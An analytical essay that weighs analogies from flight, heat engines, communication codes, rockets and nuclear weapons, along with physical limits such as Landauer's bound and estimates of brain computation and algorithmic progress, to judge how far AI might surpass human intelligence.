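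How far they get depends on what the extra resources buy. For an aircraft of fixed shape, well below the speed of sound, the power needed to overcome the drag that dominates at high speed is

$$P = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\rho\, C_D A\, V^3$$

where $\rho$ is the density of the air, $C_D$ measures how much drag the shape creates, $A$ is its area and $V$ is its speed. Eight times the power gives twice the speed, and a thousand times the power gives ten times the speed. Engineers can work this out before they build anything. Nobody has a formula for how much better a negotiator or a biologist a machine becomes with a thousand times the computing power. People on both sides have to fill that gap with evidence from somewhere else.

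Flight doesn't suggest a typical margin between machines and animals, because the ratio depends heavily on the measure. Those who expect a large gap between AI and human intelligence will naturally compare intelligence with speed or payload, where aircraft far exceed birds. Chollet, however, treats intelligence as a kind of efficiency, and airliners and godwits are fairly close in efficiency. Each side can therefore find a favourable comparison, and flight gives no way to choose between them.

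George argues that brains show general intelligence is possible, just as birds showed that heavier-than-air flight was. But the brain "is not an existence proof" for arbitrarily powerful intelligence. George compares such an intelligence to a perpetual motion machine because it would need infinite computing power or data. Similarly, birds didn't prove that anything could fly faster than sound, which rifle bullets did decades before the first supersonic aircraft.

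George's comparison rules out unlimited intelligence, but few supporters of the large-gap claim expect intelligence to be unlimited. Like the supernova in Yudkowsky's example, intelligence could have a limit that is very high.

### What machines still can't do

Hayes and Ford wrote that artificial flight "both transcends and lags far behind natural flight", and they expected the same of AI. They doubted that an aeroplane would ever land on a branch or scoop a swimming fish from the sea. Their doubt about landing on a branch was too strong, since a few research drones can now perch, but birds still perch far better.

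Zador and colleagues think the usual analogy between flight and AI is misleading because the two fields have different goals. Aeronautical engineers could ignore most of what birds do because they never wanted "bird-level" flight, but AI researchers want to match or exceed people. Engineers who wanted a machine that could fly through dense forest and land gently on a branch would have to study birds closely. Zador and colleagues argue that AI researchers who want a machine to handle the physical world as well as an animal does should likewise study animals.

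George describes a comic strip in which a researcher ignores birds, writes down a mathematical objective for flight and ends up with a catapult. A catapult is useful, and is sometimes better than flying for getting something through the air, but it doesn't fly in the way anyone had in mind. George's example from AI is a program that played the video game Breakout at a "human level" until someone changed the brightness of the screen, which hardly affects a human player. The catapult illustrates how a machine can score higher than people on a stated measure without having the ability the measure was meant to capture.

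A technology can be important even if it lacks some abilities. *Planes are still decades away from displacing most bird jobs* (2022), an essay Alexey Guzey wrote partly with the language model GPT-3, makes fun of the opposite view. Its narrator finds aircraft unimpressive because they are not "general flight" machines. No plane can throw a goat off a cliff, as an eagle can, or push a rival's eggs out of a nest, as a cuckoo chick can. The narrator therefore expects messenger pigeons to have secure careers, perhaps supervising planes, and sees no way for aircraft to change war, business or travel.

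The parody works because we know that aircraft transformed war and travel without matching the abilities of a cuckoo chick. A list of missing abilities therefore can't show that a machine will have little effect. But aircraft mostly took work from ships and trains, not from birds, whereas many people hope or fear that AI will do the jobs that people now do. Some missing abilities would prevent that. An airliner has to be able to land on a runway but doesn't need to catch fish, and each ability that an AI lacks should likewise be judged by whether the work requires it.

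### Three ways in which flight is different

Banerjee concedes that flight may be a misleading comparison because it follows well-understood physical laws, while intelligence depends more on goals, values and context. *Artificial Intelligence* (1987), a paper subtitled "building birds out of beer cans", proposed a science like aerodynamics that would state general laws of intelligence for people and machines. Hayes and Ford think computer science already provides such a science, since its ideas apply to brains and machines much as aerodynamics applies to feathers and metal.

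We do know from computer science which problems no program can solve and how quickly the computation needed to solve others grows, but not how well a particular machine will run a company or how much better than a person it could be. A better reply is that engineers can build things before they have a good theory. The Wrights had to correct the standard figure for lift themselves, and Hayes and Ford note that aerodynamics advanced rapidly only once there were flying machines to experiment on. So the lack of a theory is no reason to think that superhuman AI is impossible, but it does give us good reason to distrust anyone who uses flight to predict how far AI could surpass people.

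**Self-improvement.** A better AI might design a better AI, without the human engineers that progress in aviation always depended on. People who hold the large-gap claim can therefore say that flight understates what will happen.

Someone who thinks intelligence has a ceiling just above human level can accept all of this. Self-improving machines would reach that ceiling sooner and then stop improving. A feedback loop affects how fast a system approaches a limit, and it can remove obstacles caused by a shortage of human effort, but it can't move a limit set by logic or by the task. The difference between flight and AI therefore matters a great deal to forecasts of speed, but it strengthens the case for a large gap between humans and AI only if there is already reason to think that intelligence can go far beyond human level.

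**Beating nature at everything.** Airlines wanted to carry people and cargo quickly, and didn't need aircraft that could perch. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence requires a machine to be far ahead of humans in virtually all domains of interest. By a similar standard, no aircraft is a "superflier", even after more than a century of work. Sceptics can reasonably argue that the comparison with flight, taken at face value, implies a collection of specialised machines, each far ahead at a few tasks. Hayes and Ford looked forward to owning several such machines, which they called "useful idiot savants", for jobs such as mowing the lawn and preparing tax returns.

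Aviation never tested whether one machine could outdo birds at everything, because hardly anyone paid engineers to try. AI companies are paying for breadth, and one language model can already write code, translate and solve mathematical problems, while no helicopter doubles as a supersonic jet. This is a fair reply to anyone who treats flight as evidence against general machines, but flight isn't evidence for them either, so that evidence has to come from AI.

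### From "possible" to "far beyond"

Flight gives good support to modest claims about what is possible. Nature's version needn't be the best, a machine can work on different principles, and escaping biological limits can put it far ahead on some measures. The trouble starts when someone treats these as evidence for a large gap in intelligence. The change can be hard to notice:

> Birds showed that flight was possible, and aircraft far surpassed them. Brains show that intelligence is possible, so machines will far surpass us.

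Aircraft became much faster than birds for reasons particular to engines and drag, which don't carry over to intelligence. The analogy also leads to a different conclusion if it compares energy efficiency instead of speed. After a century of development, airliners used energy a little more efficiently than godwits, which would suggest that machines will end up a little ahead of humans. Because the conclusion depends on the measure chosen, the analogy doesn't establish how far ahead machines will be.

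An early example is Campaigne's talk, in which he compared thinking machines with flying ones and then repeated Good's prediction that a machine that learns would be the last invention people need to make. The prediction assumed that learning has no limit, which Campaigne supported only with a question in brackets: "why should it be limited?" Kelly's question about whether the limit might be us suggests the opposite, but neither question is evidence about where the limit is.

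Sceptics make a similar unsupported inference when they conclude that people are near the limit because machines can't do something yet. Songbirds land on branches better than drones do, but that doesn't mean nothing could land better than a songbird.

An analogy can sometimes establish a size. Galileo saw points of light on the dark part of the moon, just beyond the edge of the sunlit part. On earth, sunlight reaches mountain tops before it reaches the land around them, so he concluded that the moon had mountains. He could also estimate how high they were. If $R$ is the moon's radius and $d$ is the distance from the edge of the sunlight to the bright point, the height is

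$$h = \sqrt{R^2 + d^2} - R$$

If the moon's radius is about 1,000 miles and the distance $d$ is about 100 miles, the mountain is about 5 miles high. Galileo could take the geometry from the analogy with the earth, because light travels in straight lines in both places. But he had to measure $d$ on the moon, because he couldn't work out the height of its mountains from the height of the Alps.

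## Heat engines, communication codes, rockets and nuclear weapons

Flight is the usual engineering comparison for superhuman AI, but other technologies have met limits in different ways. Heat engines have a strict limit on efficiency, but their total power keeps growing. Communication codes are almost as good as they can be. Rockets can always go faster, but the fuel they need rises steeply. Nuclear weapons became far more powerful than chemical explosives by using a different physical process. Someone would expect almost no room for improvement if they compared intelligence with codes, but a great deal if they compared it with explosives. The choice of comparison needs to be justified because it can decide the conclusion.

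### Heat engines: a limit on efficiency, not on power

A heat engine, such as a steam engine or a gas turbine, takes in heat at a high temperature, turns some of it into work and gives off the rest at a lower temperature. In 1824 the French engineer Sadi Carnot showed that the two temperatures limit the share it can turn into work. UNLV's *Carnot engine* gives the limit in modern terms:

$$\eta_{\max} = 1 - \frac{T_C}{T_H}$$

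$T_H$ is the temperature of the heat source and $T_C$ that of the surroundings, both in kelvins, which count from absolute zero. According to Davidson and Webber's *The New Dawn of Turbomachinery*, parts of some gas turbines have to survive more than 1,500 °C (about 1,773 kelvins). If the surroundings are at 15 °C (288 kelvins), the limit is $1 - 288/1773$, or about 84%.

The most efficient power plant on record turned 64.2% of its fuel's energy into electricity in 2024, according to Kelsall's *Siemens’ large gas turbine breaks world record for combined cycle efficiency*. A perfect engine running at the same temperature would get only about 30% more work from the same fuel. Thomas Newcomen's steam engine of 1712 was 0.5% efficient, and James Watt's later engine was 2 to 3% efficient, according to Visualizing Energy's *Maximum efficiencies of engines and turbines, 1700-2000*. Efficiency has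 therefore risen almost 130-fold since Newcomen, but it can't double again because it can't exceed 100%.

Part of that rise came from raising the limit. Newcomen's engine used steam at about 100 °C, and no engine working between the same temperatures could have been more than 23% efficient. Better materials let later engines run hotter. Progress is now slow, and Davidson and Webber report that each extra 1% of efficiency in the latest plants has taken several years.

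Carnot's formula limits the share of heat that becomes work, but not total power. A person can sustain about 75 watts of physical effort and a draft animal about 600, according to Visualizing Energy's *How the power of machines transformed the world*. In 1903 one London electricity company needed 49 steam engines to produce about 9 megawatts, according to *Steam Revolution* (2024). The record-holding plant produces almost 850 megawatts, as much as 11 million people. All the power plants in the United States can together produce about 1,300 gigawatts, as much as 17 billion people.

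Heat engines are a good comparison for AI if intelligence is a ratio, as in Chollet's definition, and if machines can keep producing more by using more data, hardware and copies.

The comparison with heat engines holds exactly for one narrow kind of thinking, statistical inference. *A Thermodynamic Structure of Asymptotic Inference* (2026) likens the best statistical methods to Carnot engines, because a theorem limits how much any method can learn from a given amount of data. Suppose you weigh an object 100 times on a scale whose readings are typically off by 10 grams, with errors that follow a bell curve. Without other information, no unbiased method can typically get closer than $10/\sqrt{100}$, or 1 gram. A plain average achieves this, so a superintelligence could do no better with the same 100 readings. With 10,000 readings, anyone with a calculator could typically get within 0.1 grams.

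Others have applied thermodynamics to minds more broadly. Yudkowsky's essay *The Second Law of Thermodynamics, and Engines of Cognition* argues that a mind can't form accurate beliefs about something without observing it, and that an imperfectly efficient mind must give off waste heat, as a car engine does. The argument doesn't show how near people are to these limits. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) proposes measuring efficiency in bits per joule, but explicitly not as a universal score for intelligence. *Watts-Per-Intelligence* (2025) derives a minimum energy for each unit of intelligence, but only by assuming that intelligence grows at most in proportion to the number of irreversible computing steps.

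Ord distinguishes efficiency from total output most clearly. Even with the best possible algorithms and hardware, a mind powered by a whole galaxy might be more intelligent than one powered by a single star, though the larger mind would take a very long time to build.

Steam engines also appear in arguments about AI and jobs. DeLong (2026), in *The Vibe-Horsing Coal-&-Steam Revolution of the 1700s*, asks whether workers are more like coal or horses. More efficient engines made coal more useful, so people burned far more of it, but engines eventually replaced horses. This comparison is about demand for human work and would be just as relevant if machines never became more intelligent than people.

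### Communication codes: almost at the limit

Noise on a radio link or telephone line can turn a 0 into a 1. A code adds extra digits so that the receiver can correct such errors, and the simplest way is to send every digit three times. In 1948 the mathematician Claude Shannon proved how fast anyone can send information reliably over a noisy channel:

$$C = B \log_2\left(1 + \frac{S}{N}\right)$$

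$C$ is the capacity in bits per second, $B$ is the range of frequencies available in hertz, and $S/N$ is the power of the signal divided by the power of the noise. A telephone line with a range of 3,000 hertz and a signal 1,000 times as strong as the noise can carry about 29,900 bits per second. A good enough code can make errors as rare as you like at any rate below that limit, but no code can do so above it.

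Shannon proved that such codes exist without showing how to build practical ones. Engineers measure a code's distance from the limit in decibels, a logarithmic unit in which 10 decibels means ten times the power. With no code, a simple transmitter needs about nine times the theoretical minimum energy per bit to keep errors down to one in 100,000. The "turbo codes" of 1993 came within about 0.7 decibels of the limit, or 17% more power than the minimum. In 2001 Sae-Young Chung and three colleagues designed a code that, by their calculations, would come within 0.0045 decibels, or 0.1%, if the blocks of data were long enough. In simulations with blocks of ten million digits, they came within 0.04 decibels, or just under 1%.

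For channels like these, codes came close to the limit about fifty years after it was proved. Even a much more intelligent designer, human or machine, could reduce the power needed only slightly further. According to the near-ceiling claim, human intelligence is similarly close to its limit, and codes show that a field can get that close.

We know codes are near their limit because Shannon's formula gives that limit independently of anyone's attempts to reach it. A long period without better codes would have been much weaker evidence. Chollet's version of the near-ceiling claim needs a similar measurement. We can calculate the smallest possible error for the averaging of weights, and the average achieves it, but we have no such measurement for medicine or negotiation.

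Researchers might find hints of a ceiling without such a calculation by comparing systems with different designs. Turbo codes and the codes Chung's team used have different designs, but both ended up just below the same limit. If people and several very different AI systems had the same information about a forecasting problem and all levelled off at nearly the same error rate, that would suggest that the problem itself was limiting their accuracy. The evidence would be weaker if the systems had all learned from the same human writing.

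Communication kept improving even after codes became nearly perfect. Doubling the signal power on the telephone line adds only about 10% to its capacity, but doubling the range of frequencies doubles the capacity, provided the signal stays 1,000 times as strong as the noise. Optical fibres use a far wider range of frequencies than telephone wires do.

### Rockets: no ceiling, but a rising price

A rocket speeds up by throwing exhaust out behind it. The Russian schoolteacher Konstantin Tsiolkovsky published the equation for its gain in speed in 1903:

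$$\Delta v = v_e \ln\left(\frac{m_0}{m_1}\right)$$

Here $v_e$ is the speed of the exhaust, $m_0$ is the rocket's mass with its propellant and $m_1$ is its mass without. The *mass ratio* is $m_0/m_1$. With an exhaust speed of 4.3 km/s, which is good for a chemical rocket, a mass ratio of 10 gives a change in speed of 9.9 km/s. Doubling the ratio to 20 gives 12.9 km/s, only 30% more, because the extra propellant has to speed up the rest of the propellant as well as the cargo.

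The equation sets no maximum speed, but the amount of propellant needed soon becomes impractically large. Reaching 43 km/s, ten times the exhaust speed, would take a mass ratio of about 22,000. An ion engine, which uses electricity to throw out exhaust at around 30 km/s, could reach the same speed with a ratio of about 4. But its thrust is far too weak to lift anything off the ground, so it can't replace a chemical rocket for launch.

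A 30% gain can also matter more than it sounds. Allowing for gravity and air resistance, a rocket needs about 9.4 km/s to reach a low orbit and about 12.6 km/s to leave the earth. Raising the rocket's mass ratio from 10 to 20 therefore lets it leave the earth rather than only orbit it.

The rocket comparison would suit AI if each equal step in capability required multiplying effective compute by the same factor. Genewein and colleagues treat this as one possibility and say that progress would then be slow. They also describe an alternative in which capability grows in proportion to effective compute, and so exponentially. They estimate that effective compute grows roughly tenfold a year, because hardware gets 1.5 times better for its price, spending grows 2.5-fold and algorithms become three times as efficient, which multiply to about 11. If spending stopped growing, effective compute would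 grow 4.5-fold a year. In the rocket pattern, the yearly gain in capability depends on the logarithm of this growth factor, so it would fall only to $\ln 4.5/\ln 11.25$, or 62% of what it was.

More efficient algorithms are like extra propellant in this calculation, because they only multiply the computing power inside the logarithm. A method that got more capability from each doubling of computing power would be like a faster exhaust, and could matter much more.

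Some evidence counts against the rocket pattern. If effective compute grows exponentially at a steady rate, the pattern would make benchmark scores rise in a straight line over time. Genewein and colleagues cite the International AI Safety Report, which found that scores on many benchmarks had risen at an accelerating rate in recent years. But those scores are percentages, so the acceleration may come from the choice of scale.

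### Nuclear weapons: a new process

The energy that an explosive releases comes from a small loss of mass:

$$E = f m c^2$$

$m$ is the mass of the explosive, $c$ is the speed of light and $f$ is the fraction of the mass that becomes energy. Chemical explosives rearrange the electrons around atoms, and for TNT $f$ is about 0.00000000005. Fission splits the nucleus, which raises $f$ to about 0.0009. A kilogram of uranium-235 would release about 80 trillion joules if every atom split, compared with 4.2 million for TNT and about 6 million for the strongest chemical explosives. That is roughly ten to twenty million times as much.

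The first bombs released far less energy per kilogram of total weight than per kilogram of material split, because each weighed more than four tonnes and split only about a kilogram. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports that explosives had improved from about 0.5 to 2 times the strength of TNT over roughly a thousand years. The first nuclear weapons then reached about 4,500 times. Despite this jump in energy per kilogram, they weren't clearly cheaper for the same explosive force.

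Grace suggests several possible reasons for the jump. Physicists had only recently discovered fission, so by the time anyone understood that a bomb was possible, building one was already worth a huge effort. A government then spent far more on the bomb than anyone had spent on explosives research before. A chain reaction also needs a minimum amount of material, so a smaller amount doesn't produce a proportionally smaller nuclear explosion.

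Nuclear weapons would be the right comparison if AI came to learn or reason in a way much more powerful than anything brains do. Current AI might already be an early version of this, or it might be more like a better chemical explosive. Nothing in physics implies that such a method exists. Even nuclear explosives have a limit, because turning all their mass into energy would release only about 1,100 times as much as fission does.

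Ord borrows the term *generation time* from the physics of nuclear chain reactions, where it means the average time between one fission and those it causes. Ord uses it for the time an AI takes to produce its improved successor, and shows that this time strongly affects how explosive progress can be. A shorter generation time makes a bomb release its energy faster, but doesn't increase the energy in a uranium nucleus.

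### How often technology jumps

AI Impacts looked for sudden jumps in technological records to help judge whether AI might make one. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated until 2020) covers 38 trends in about 21 areas, from ship size to superconductors. The researchers collected promising examples from their own knowledge, online searches and other people's suggestions. AI Impacts (2019) acknowledges that this wasn't a formal procedure and that it heavily favoured technologies with large jumps. The results are therefore something like an upper bound on how common jumps are.

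They measured each jump in years of earlier progress. Suppose a record stands at 600 units and has been rising by 2 units a year, and five years later somebody reaches 800. The 200-unit gain would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so the jump is 95 years. They counted jumps of more than 10 years and called those of at least 100 years large. They called a jump "robust" if it clearly broke with the earlier trend.

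| | Jumps | Trends with at least one (of 38) |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10 years | 88 | 20 |
| At least 100 years | 39 | 15 |
| At least 100 years and robust | 14 | 12 |

Ten events caused the 14 large, robust jumps. They include an Egyptian pyramid, the first two transatlantic telegraph cables, nuclear weapons and the first intercontinental missile. On average, such jumps accounted for about 14% of the progress in a trend, so most progress was more gradual, even in a collection biased toward jumps.

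The size of the jumps in aviation depends on the measure. The airspeed record had only one jump of more than ten years between 1903 and 1976, a 19-year jump when the Fairey Delta 2 flew in 1956. But the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, was a 351-year jump in how fast a military payload could cross the ocean. Aeroplanes had been getting faster for years, but they didn't count towards that record because none could fly the roughly 1,600 miles required. The first that could was about four times as fast as the best ocean liner.

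Nuclear weapons increased explosive power per kilogram by as much as about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate. As a rough illustration, if explosives became four times as powerful in a thousand years, their power doubled every 500 years. Going from 2 to 4,500 times the strength of TNT takes about 11 doublings, or some 5,600 years at that rate.

The number of years therefore depends heavily on how slow progress was before, and also on the curve the researchers expected to continue. The steamship *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead if ship sizes would otherwise have grown linearly or exponentially, but only 11 to 13 years ahead if they were following the accelerating curve that seemed to fit warships.

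Neither of the two AI trends in the study had a jump equal to more than ten years of progress. One was the error rate in an image-recognition contest, with only a few years of data. The other was the rating of the best chess program from 1984 to 2018. Chess programs overtook the best human players during that period and went far beyond them, so a wide gap can open without such a jump. The study is more useful for judging how much warning people would get than how far AI can go.

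### Telling the patterns apart

Ten times the input would improve the four technologies by very different amounts. The last column applies each pattern to AI, but only as a suggestion about what to look for.

| Pattern | What ten times the input buys | AI would fit if |
|---|---|---|
| Heat engine | Ten times the fuel gives ten times the work at the same efficiency | Learning from each example stopped improving, but total output kept rising with resources |
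| Code | Ten times the computing power for decoding saves at most about 1% of signal power | Very different systems levelled off just below a calculated best score |
| Rocket | A mass ratio of 100 instead of 10 doubles the gain in speed | Each tenfold increase in compute added an equal step on a meaningful scale |
| Nuclear weapon | Ten times the TNT gives ten times the energy, but no nuclear explosion | A new method broke sharply with the old trend without much more compute |

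The heat-engine and rocket patterns are easy to confuse because more resources give more results in both. Looking at how the extra computing power was used helps to tell them apart. Running ten copies of a model to answer ten times as many questions of the same difficulty fits the heat-engine pattern. Using ten times the computing power on a single model to answer slightly harder questions is more like a rocket. AI companies do both, so parts of one company's progress could follow different patterns.

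It is harder to distinguish a field that has reached its ceiling from one that has stalled. Superconductors, which carry electricity with no resistance, work only below a certain temperature. Grace recounts that physicists understood the accepted theory of 1957 to rule out superconductors above about 30 kelvins. For decades the record temperature rose slowly, apparently towards that limit. Then in 1986 researchers unexpectedly found a ceramic that worked at around 30 kelvins, and the next year a related one worked at over 90. The 30-kelvin limit applied only to one kind of superconductor, unlike Shannon's limit, which applies to every possible code.

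## Limits from physics, hardware and algorithms

The 30-kelvin barrier applied to only one kind of superconductor, and a plateau in AI might likewise apply to only one kind of chip or one way of training. Ord lists six ceilings at which a self-improving AI could level off. The last column of the table below adds what might raise each ceiling.

| Ceiling | Why progress could stop there | What might raise it |
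|---|---|---|
| Intelligence itself | Even an ideal reasoner has to run experiments and can't predict everything | Nothing |
| Intelligence per unit of resources | Perfect hardware and algorithms still need energy, and our solar system has one star | More resources, very slowly |
| The kind of hardware | The best possible silicon chip may be far below the physical limits | Something other than silicon chips |
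| The kind of algorithm | The best possible neural network may make poor use of its computing power | A different method |
| Training data | The data leave out much of what people know but never write down | Experiments, simulations, practice |
| The starting system | The first AI in the series may have flaws that stop it from getting far | Help from human researchers |

AI progress stops at the lowest of the limits on it. Suppose today's best system scores 100 on some open-ended measure, the available data would support a score of 300, and the best neural network could reach 5,000 with better data. Progress would level off at 300, and a faster chip would not raise that score until someone found better data. A self-improving AI might therefore stop far below the limits of intelligence itself, and two such AIs might stop at different levels. Ord observes that people sometimes assume such an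 AI would stop only at the limits of intelligence, and then model it as omniscient or perfectly rational.

The near-ceiling claim is true only if there is a limit close to human level that no new chip, method or dataset could raise. Such a limit could come from the tasks themselves or from physics, and the physical limits are easier to calculate.

### The physical bounds

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information releases a minimum amount of heat:

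$$E_{\min} = kT \ln 2$$

$k$ is Boltzmann's constant, $1.38 \times 10^{-23}$ joules per kelvin, and $T$ is the temperature in kelvins. At body temperature, 310 kelvins, the minimum is about $3 \times 10^{-21}$ joules. The brain runs on about 20 watts, or 20 joules a second, so it can erase at most

$$\frac{20}{3 \times 10^{-21}} \approx 7 \times 10^{21} \text{ bits per second}$$

Cooling a computer lowers the minimum energy needed to erase a bit, but on Earth it saves no energy overall. At 4 kelvins, the minimum heat released by erasing a bit is a 75th of what it is at room temperature. However, Carnot's limit means that a refrigerator uses at least as much energy pumping that heat into a warm room as the cooling saved.

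Two other bounds are far higher. In 1962 Hans Bremermann used quantum mechanics to estimate that a kilogram of matter can process at most $c^2/h$, or about $1.4 \times 10^{50}$, bits a second, where $c$ is the speed of light and $h$ is Planck's constant. In 1981 Jacob Bekenstein derived a limit on the information that a region of space with a given radius and energy can hold. For a sphere with the mass and volume of a brain, the limit is about $2.6 \times 10^{42}$ bits. The brain has at most about $10^{15}$ synapses, the junctions between neurons, and each probably stores a few bits, so the brain holds less than $10^{-26}$ of that limit. Nobody expects engineers to get near either bound. A computer at Bremermann's limit would have to turn its entire mass into energy and compute with that energy.

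The speed of light limits how large a machine can be before its parts spend most of their time waiting for signals from one another. If a nerve fibre carries a signal at 10 metres per second, the signal takes 15 milliseconds to cross a brain 15 centimetres wide. Light travels 4,500 kilometres in that time, so a machine as wide as a continent could send a signal across itself just as quickly. A machine that did everything else a million times as fast as a brain would have to fit within 4.5 metres to keep the same ratio of computing time to waiting time.

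### Comparing the brain with Landauer's limit

Landauer's limit is the only one of these bounds that anyone seriously thinks the brain might be close to. Checking this requires an estimate of how much computing the brain does. Joe Carlsmith made the best-known one in 2020 for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He estimated how many floating-point operations (such as additions and multiplications) per second, or FLOP/s, a computer would need to match the brain at its tasks.

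One of Carlsmith's methods counts signals between neurons. The brain has between $10^{14}$ and $10^{15}$ synapses, and each receives a signal on average between once every ten seconds and once a second, for a total of $10^{13}$ to $10^{15}$ signals a second. He allowed 1 to 100 operations per signal, which gives $10^{13}$ to $10^{17}$ FLOP/s. After trying other methods, he concluded that $10^{15}$ FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough to match the brain's performance, and that a computer is unlikely to need more than $10^{21}$.

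Landauer's $7 \times 10^{21}$ and Carlsmith's $10^{15}$ have different units, so their ratio of 7 million doesn't show how much more efficient the brain could be. Landauer's limit counts erased bits, while Carlsmith's estimate counts floating-point operations. Each operation combines two numbers of perhaps 16 bits each, and an ordinary chip erases thousands of bits to do it. Landauer's minimum also leaves no margin for reliability. In a simple model, keeping errors down to one in $10^{15}$ takes about 50 times as much energy per bit. If each operation erases 10,000 bits at that higher energy, 20 watts would support about $1.3 \times 10^{16}$ FLOP/s, and the factor of 7 million would fall to 13.

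The factor is just as sensitive to Carlsmith's estimate. If matching the brain takes only $10^{13}$ FLOP/s, the factor rises from 13 to 1,300. If it takes $10^{17}$, the brain already does better than the supposed limit, which would mean it doesn't work like an ordinary chip. Carlsmith's figure describes a computer that could replace the brain, not the operations the brain itself performs. Similarly, a computer might need thousands of operations a second to simulate a bouncing spring, although the spring performs none of them.

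### Is the brain already near the limit?

Jacob Cannell argued in *Brain Efficiency: Much More than You Wanted to Know* (2022) that the brain is close to the practical limits for a conventional computer of its size and power consumption. If so, engineers who match the brain will have little room left to improve their hardware, whereas if the brain fell short of those limits by a factor of a million, they could match it and then improve another millionfold.

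If $10^{14}$ signals reach synapses each second, the brain uses about $2 \times 10^{-13}$ joules for each, roughly 70 million times Landauer's minimum for one bit. Cannell thinks most of that is unavoidable because a synapse does something closer to a multiplication than to erasing a bit, its output has to be fairly reliable, and signals have to travel. He models a wire as a chain of tiny cells, each of which needs enough energy to pass the bit to the next. That comes to roughly $10^{-13}$ joules per millimetre, about what the wires on real chips use.

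The physicist Steven Byrnes disputed this account of wires in 2023. He argued that the losses on a chip depend on its voltage, which today's transistors keep high, and not on a law about passing bits between cells. The energy stored in a charged wire is

$$E = \tfrac{1}{2} C V^2$$

where $C$ is its capacitance and $V$ the voltage. A millimetre of chip wire has a capacitance of about 0.2 picofarads, so at one volt the energy is $10^{-13}$ joules, the same as in Cannell's model. At 10 millivolts, it would be a ten-thousandth of that, and the signal would still be far stronger than the thermal noise in the wire. Ordinary transistors don't switch reliably at 10 millivolts, so the obstacle is the transistor and not the wire. Optical fibres also carry bits for kilometres on far less energy than a chain of cells would need. They are harder to use for very short connections, because the wavelength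 of the light is about as long as a synapse is wide.

A second reply is that Landauer's limit applies only to erasing information. In 1973 Charles Bennett showed that a computer can do any calculation without erasing its intermediate results. It keeps them until it has copied out the answer, then runs backwards to undo the steps that produced them. Such a *reversible computer* could use less energy per step than Landauer's limit, but it would need more memory and more steps, and would save the most energy when run slowly. Cannell's claim is about conventional computers, and nobody has yet built a reversible one that can compete with them.

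Critics also point to the brain's slowness. The fastest nerve fibres carry signals at about 120 metres per second, less than a millionth of the speed of light, and neurons rarely fire more than a few hundred times a second, while chips switch billions of times. Cannell accepts that machines can be much faster, and sees the brain's slowness as a result of its small energy budget. A brain that ran a thousand times as fast with the same energy per signal would need 20 kilowatts and would overheat, whereas a liquid-cooled rack in a data centre can remove more than 100 kilowatts of heat.

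I find nothing in physics that puts the brain at a limit, since every step of Cannell's case depends on conventional parts.

He is more likely to be right about the narrower claim that a 20-watt computer built from ordinary wires and switches, and small enough to fit in a skull, might not beat the brain by much.

### Efficiency per watt and total power

Even if Cannell is right, his argument limits only what a machine can do with 20 watts, and a data centre can use hundreds of megawatts. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* expected the first one-gigawatt campuses for a single AI company, including OpenAI's site in Abilene, to be finished in 2026. A gigawatt could power 50 million brains at 20 watts each.

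Chips are less efficient than brains, at least on Carlsmith's central estimate that a brain does the equivalent of $10^{15}$ FLOP/s. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, does about $10^{15}$ FLOP/s on 700 watts, which is 35 times the brain's power. If cooling and other equipment double the power needed per chip, a gigawatt can run about 700,000 H100s. Together they would do as much computing as 700,000 brains on the central estimate, or 7,000 brains if a brain does the equivalent of $10^{17}$ FLOP/s. Chips have room to improve. If each operation needs 10,000 reliable erasures, a conventional chip could become almost 500 times as efficient as the H100 before it reached the physical limit.

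So neither energy nor hardware limits intelligence to near human level. But depending on its software, a data centre with the computing power of 700,000 brains might only run many ordinary minds, or one mind that isn't much better than a person's.

### How far software can improve

Better algorithms let a system do the same work with less computing power. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects three closely matching estimates of how fast this happens for language models. By these estimates, the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves every six to eight months, roughly a threefold gain in efficiency each year.

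Human learning is one indication of how much room is left. At $10^{15}$ FLOP/s, a brain does about $10^{24}$ operations in its first 30 years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with less than $10^{26}$, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report. A person may therefore learn with about a hundredth of that computation, although Carlsmith's range allows anything from a ten-thousandth to the same amount. The comparison is rough, because people start with a brain that evolution shaped, and they learn different things than a language model does.

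Davidson and Houlden estimated in 2025 how much further software could improve once AI can do all the work of AI researchers. They found that it could become 6 to 16 orders of magnitude more efficient, which is a gain of between a million and ten million billion times. If efficiency tripled each year, that would take about 13 to 34 years, but it could take much less time if AI does the research faster than people do.

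The range starts from the gap between machine and human learning and adds an allowance for going beyond the brain. To get that allowance, Davidson asked people how efficiency could improve past the brain's level and by how much, then had others review the answers. In a discussion of *how quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Davidson called the part covering all other possible improvements "especially ungrounded" and agreed that the true uncertainty is much wider than the model's range. The estimate is therefore informed guesswork, unlike Shannon's limit for codes, which is proved.

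Greater efficiency may also not improve performance on some tasks. Much recent progress came from *reinforcement learning*, in which a model practises and a program rewards it for correct answers. Ord points out that even with unlimited computing power, performance may plateau on tasks where a program can't check the answers.

People most often expect AI to hit a ceiling soon in training data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tested how much data had contributed to past gains by training small models on different combinations of public model designs and public datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. Newer data cut the computing power needed for a given result by a factor of 12.0, and newer designs cut it by a factor of 3.7. Researchers thus made large gains by collecting, selecting and cleaning text, so the data ceiling has been rising. But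 the largest of these models used $10^{19}$ operations, a ten-millionth of $10^{26}$, and the balance may differ at full scale. Genewein and colleagues think AI systems may get around a shortage of good text by generating their own data as they act in simulations and in the real world.

### Can self-improvement sustain itself?

A software limit many orders of magnitude away matters less if progress becomes very slow before reaching it. In a 2026 guest post on Noahpinion, the futurist Ramez Naam estimated that the loop in which AI improves AI would need to be about 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, let alone accelerate.

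A simple model shows what that could mean. Suppose every 1% improvement in AI helps to produce a further $\lambda$% without extra human effort, which produces another $\lambda^2$%, and so on. The total is

$$1 + \lambda + \lambda^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-\lambda}$$

as long as $\lambda$ is below 1. At 1 or above, the improvements never die out. A loop that is 5 to 10 times too weak has a $\lambda$ of 0.1 to 0.2, so it would add only 11% to 25% to the progress that people and new hardware produce anyway.

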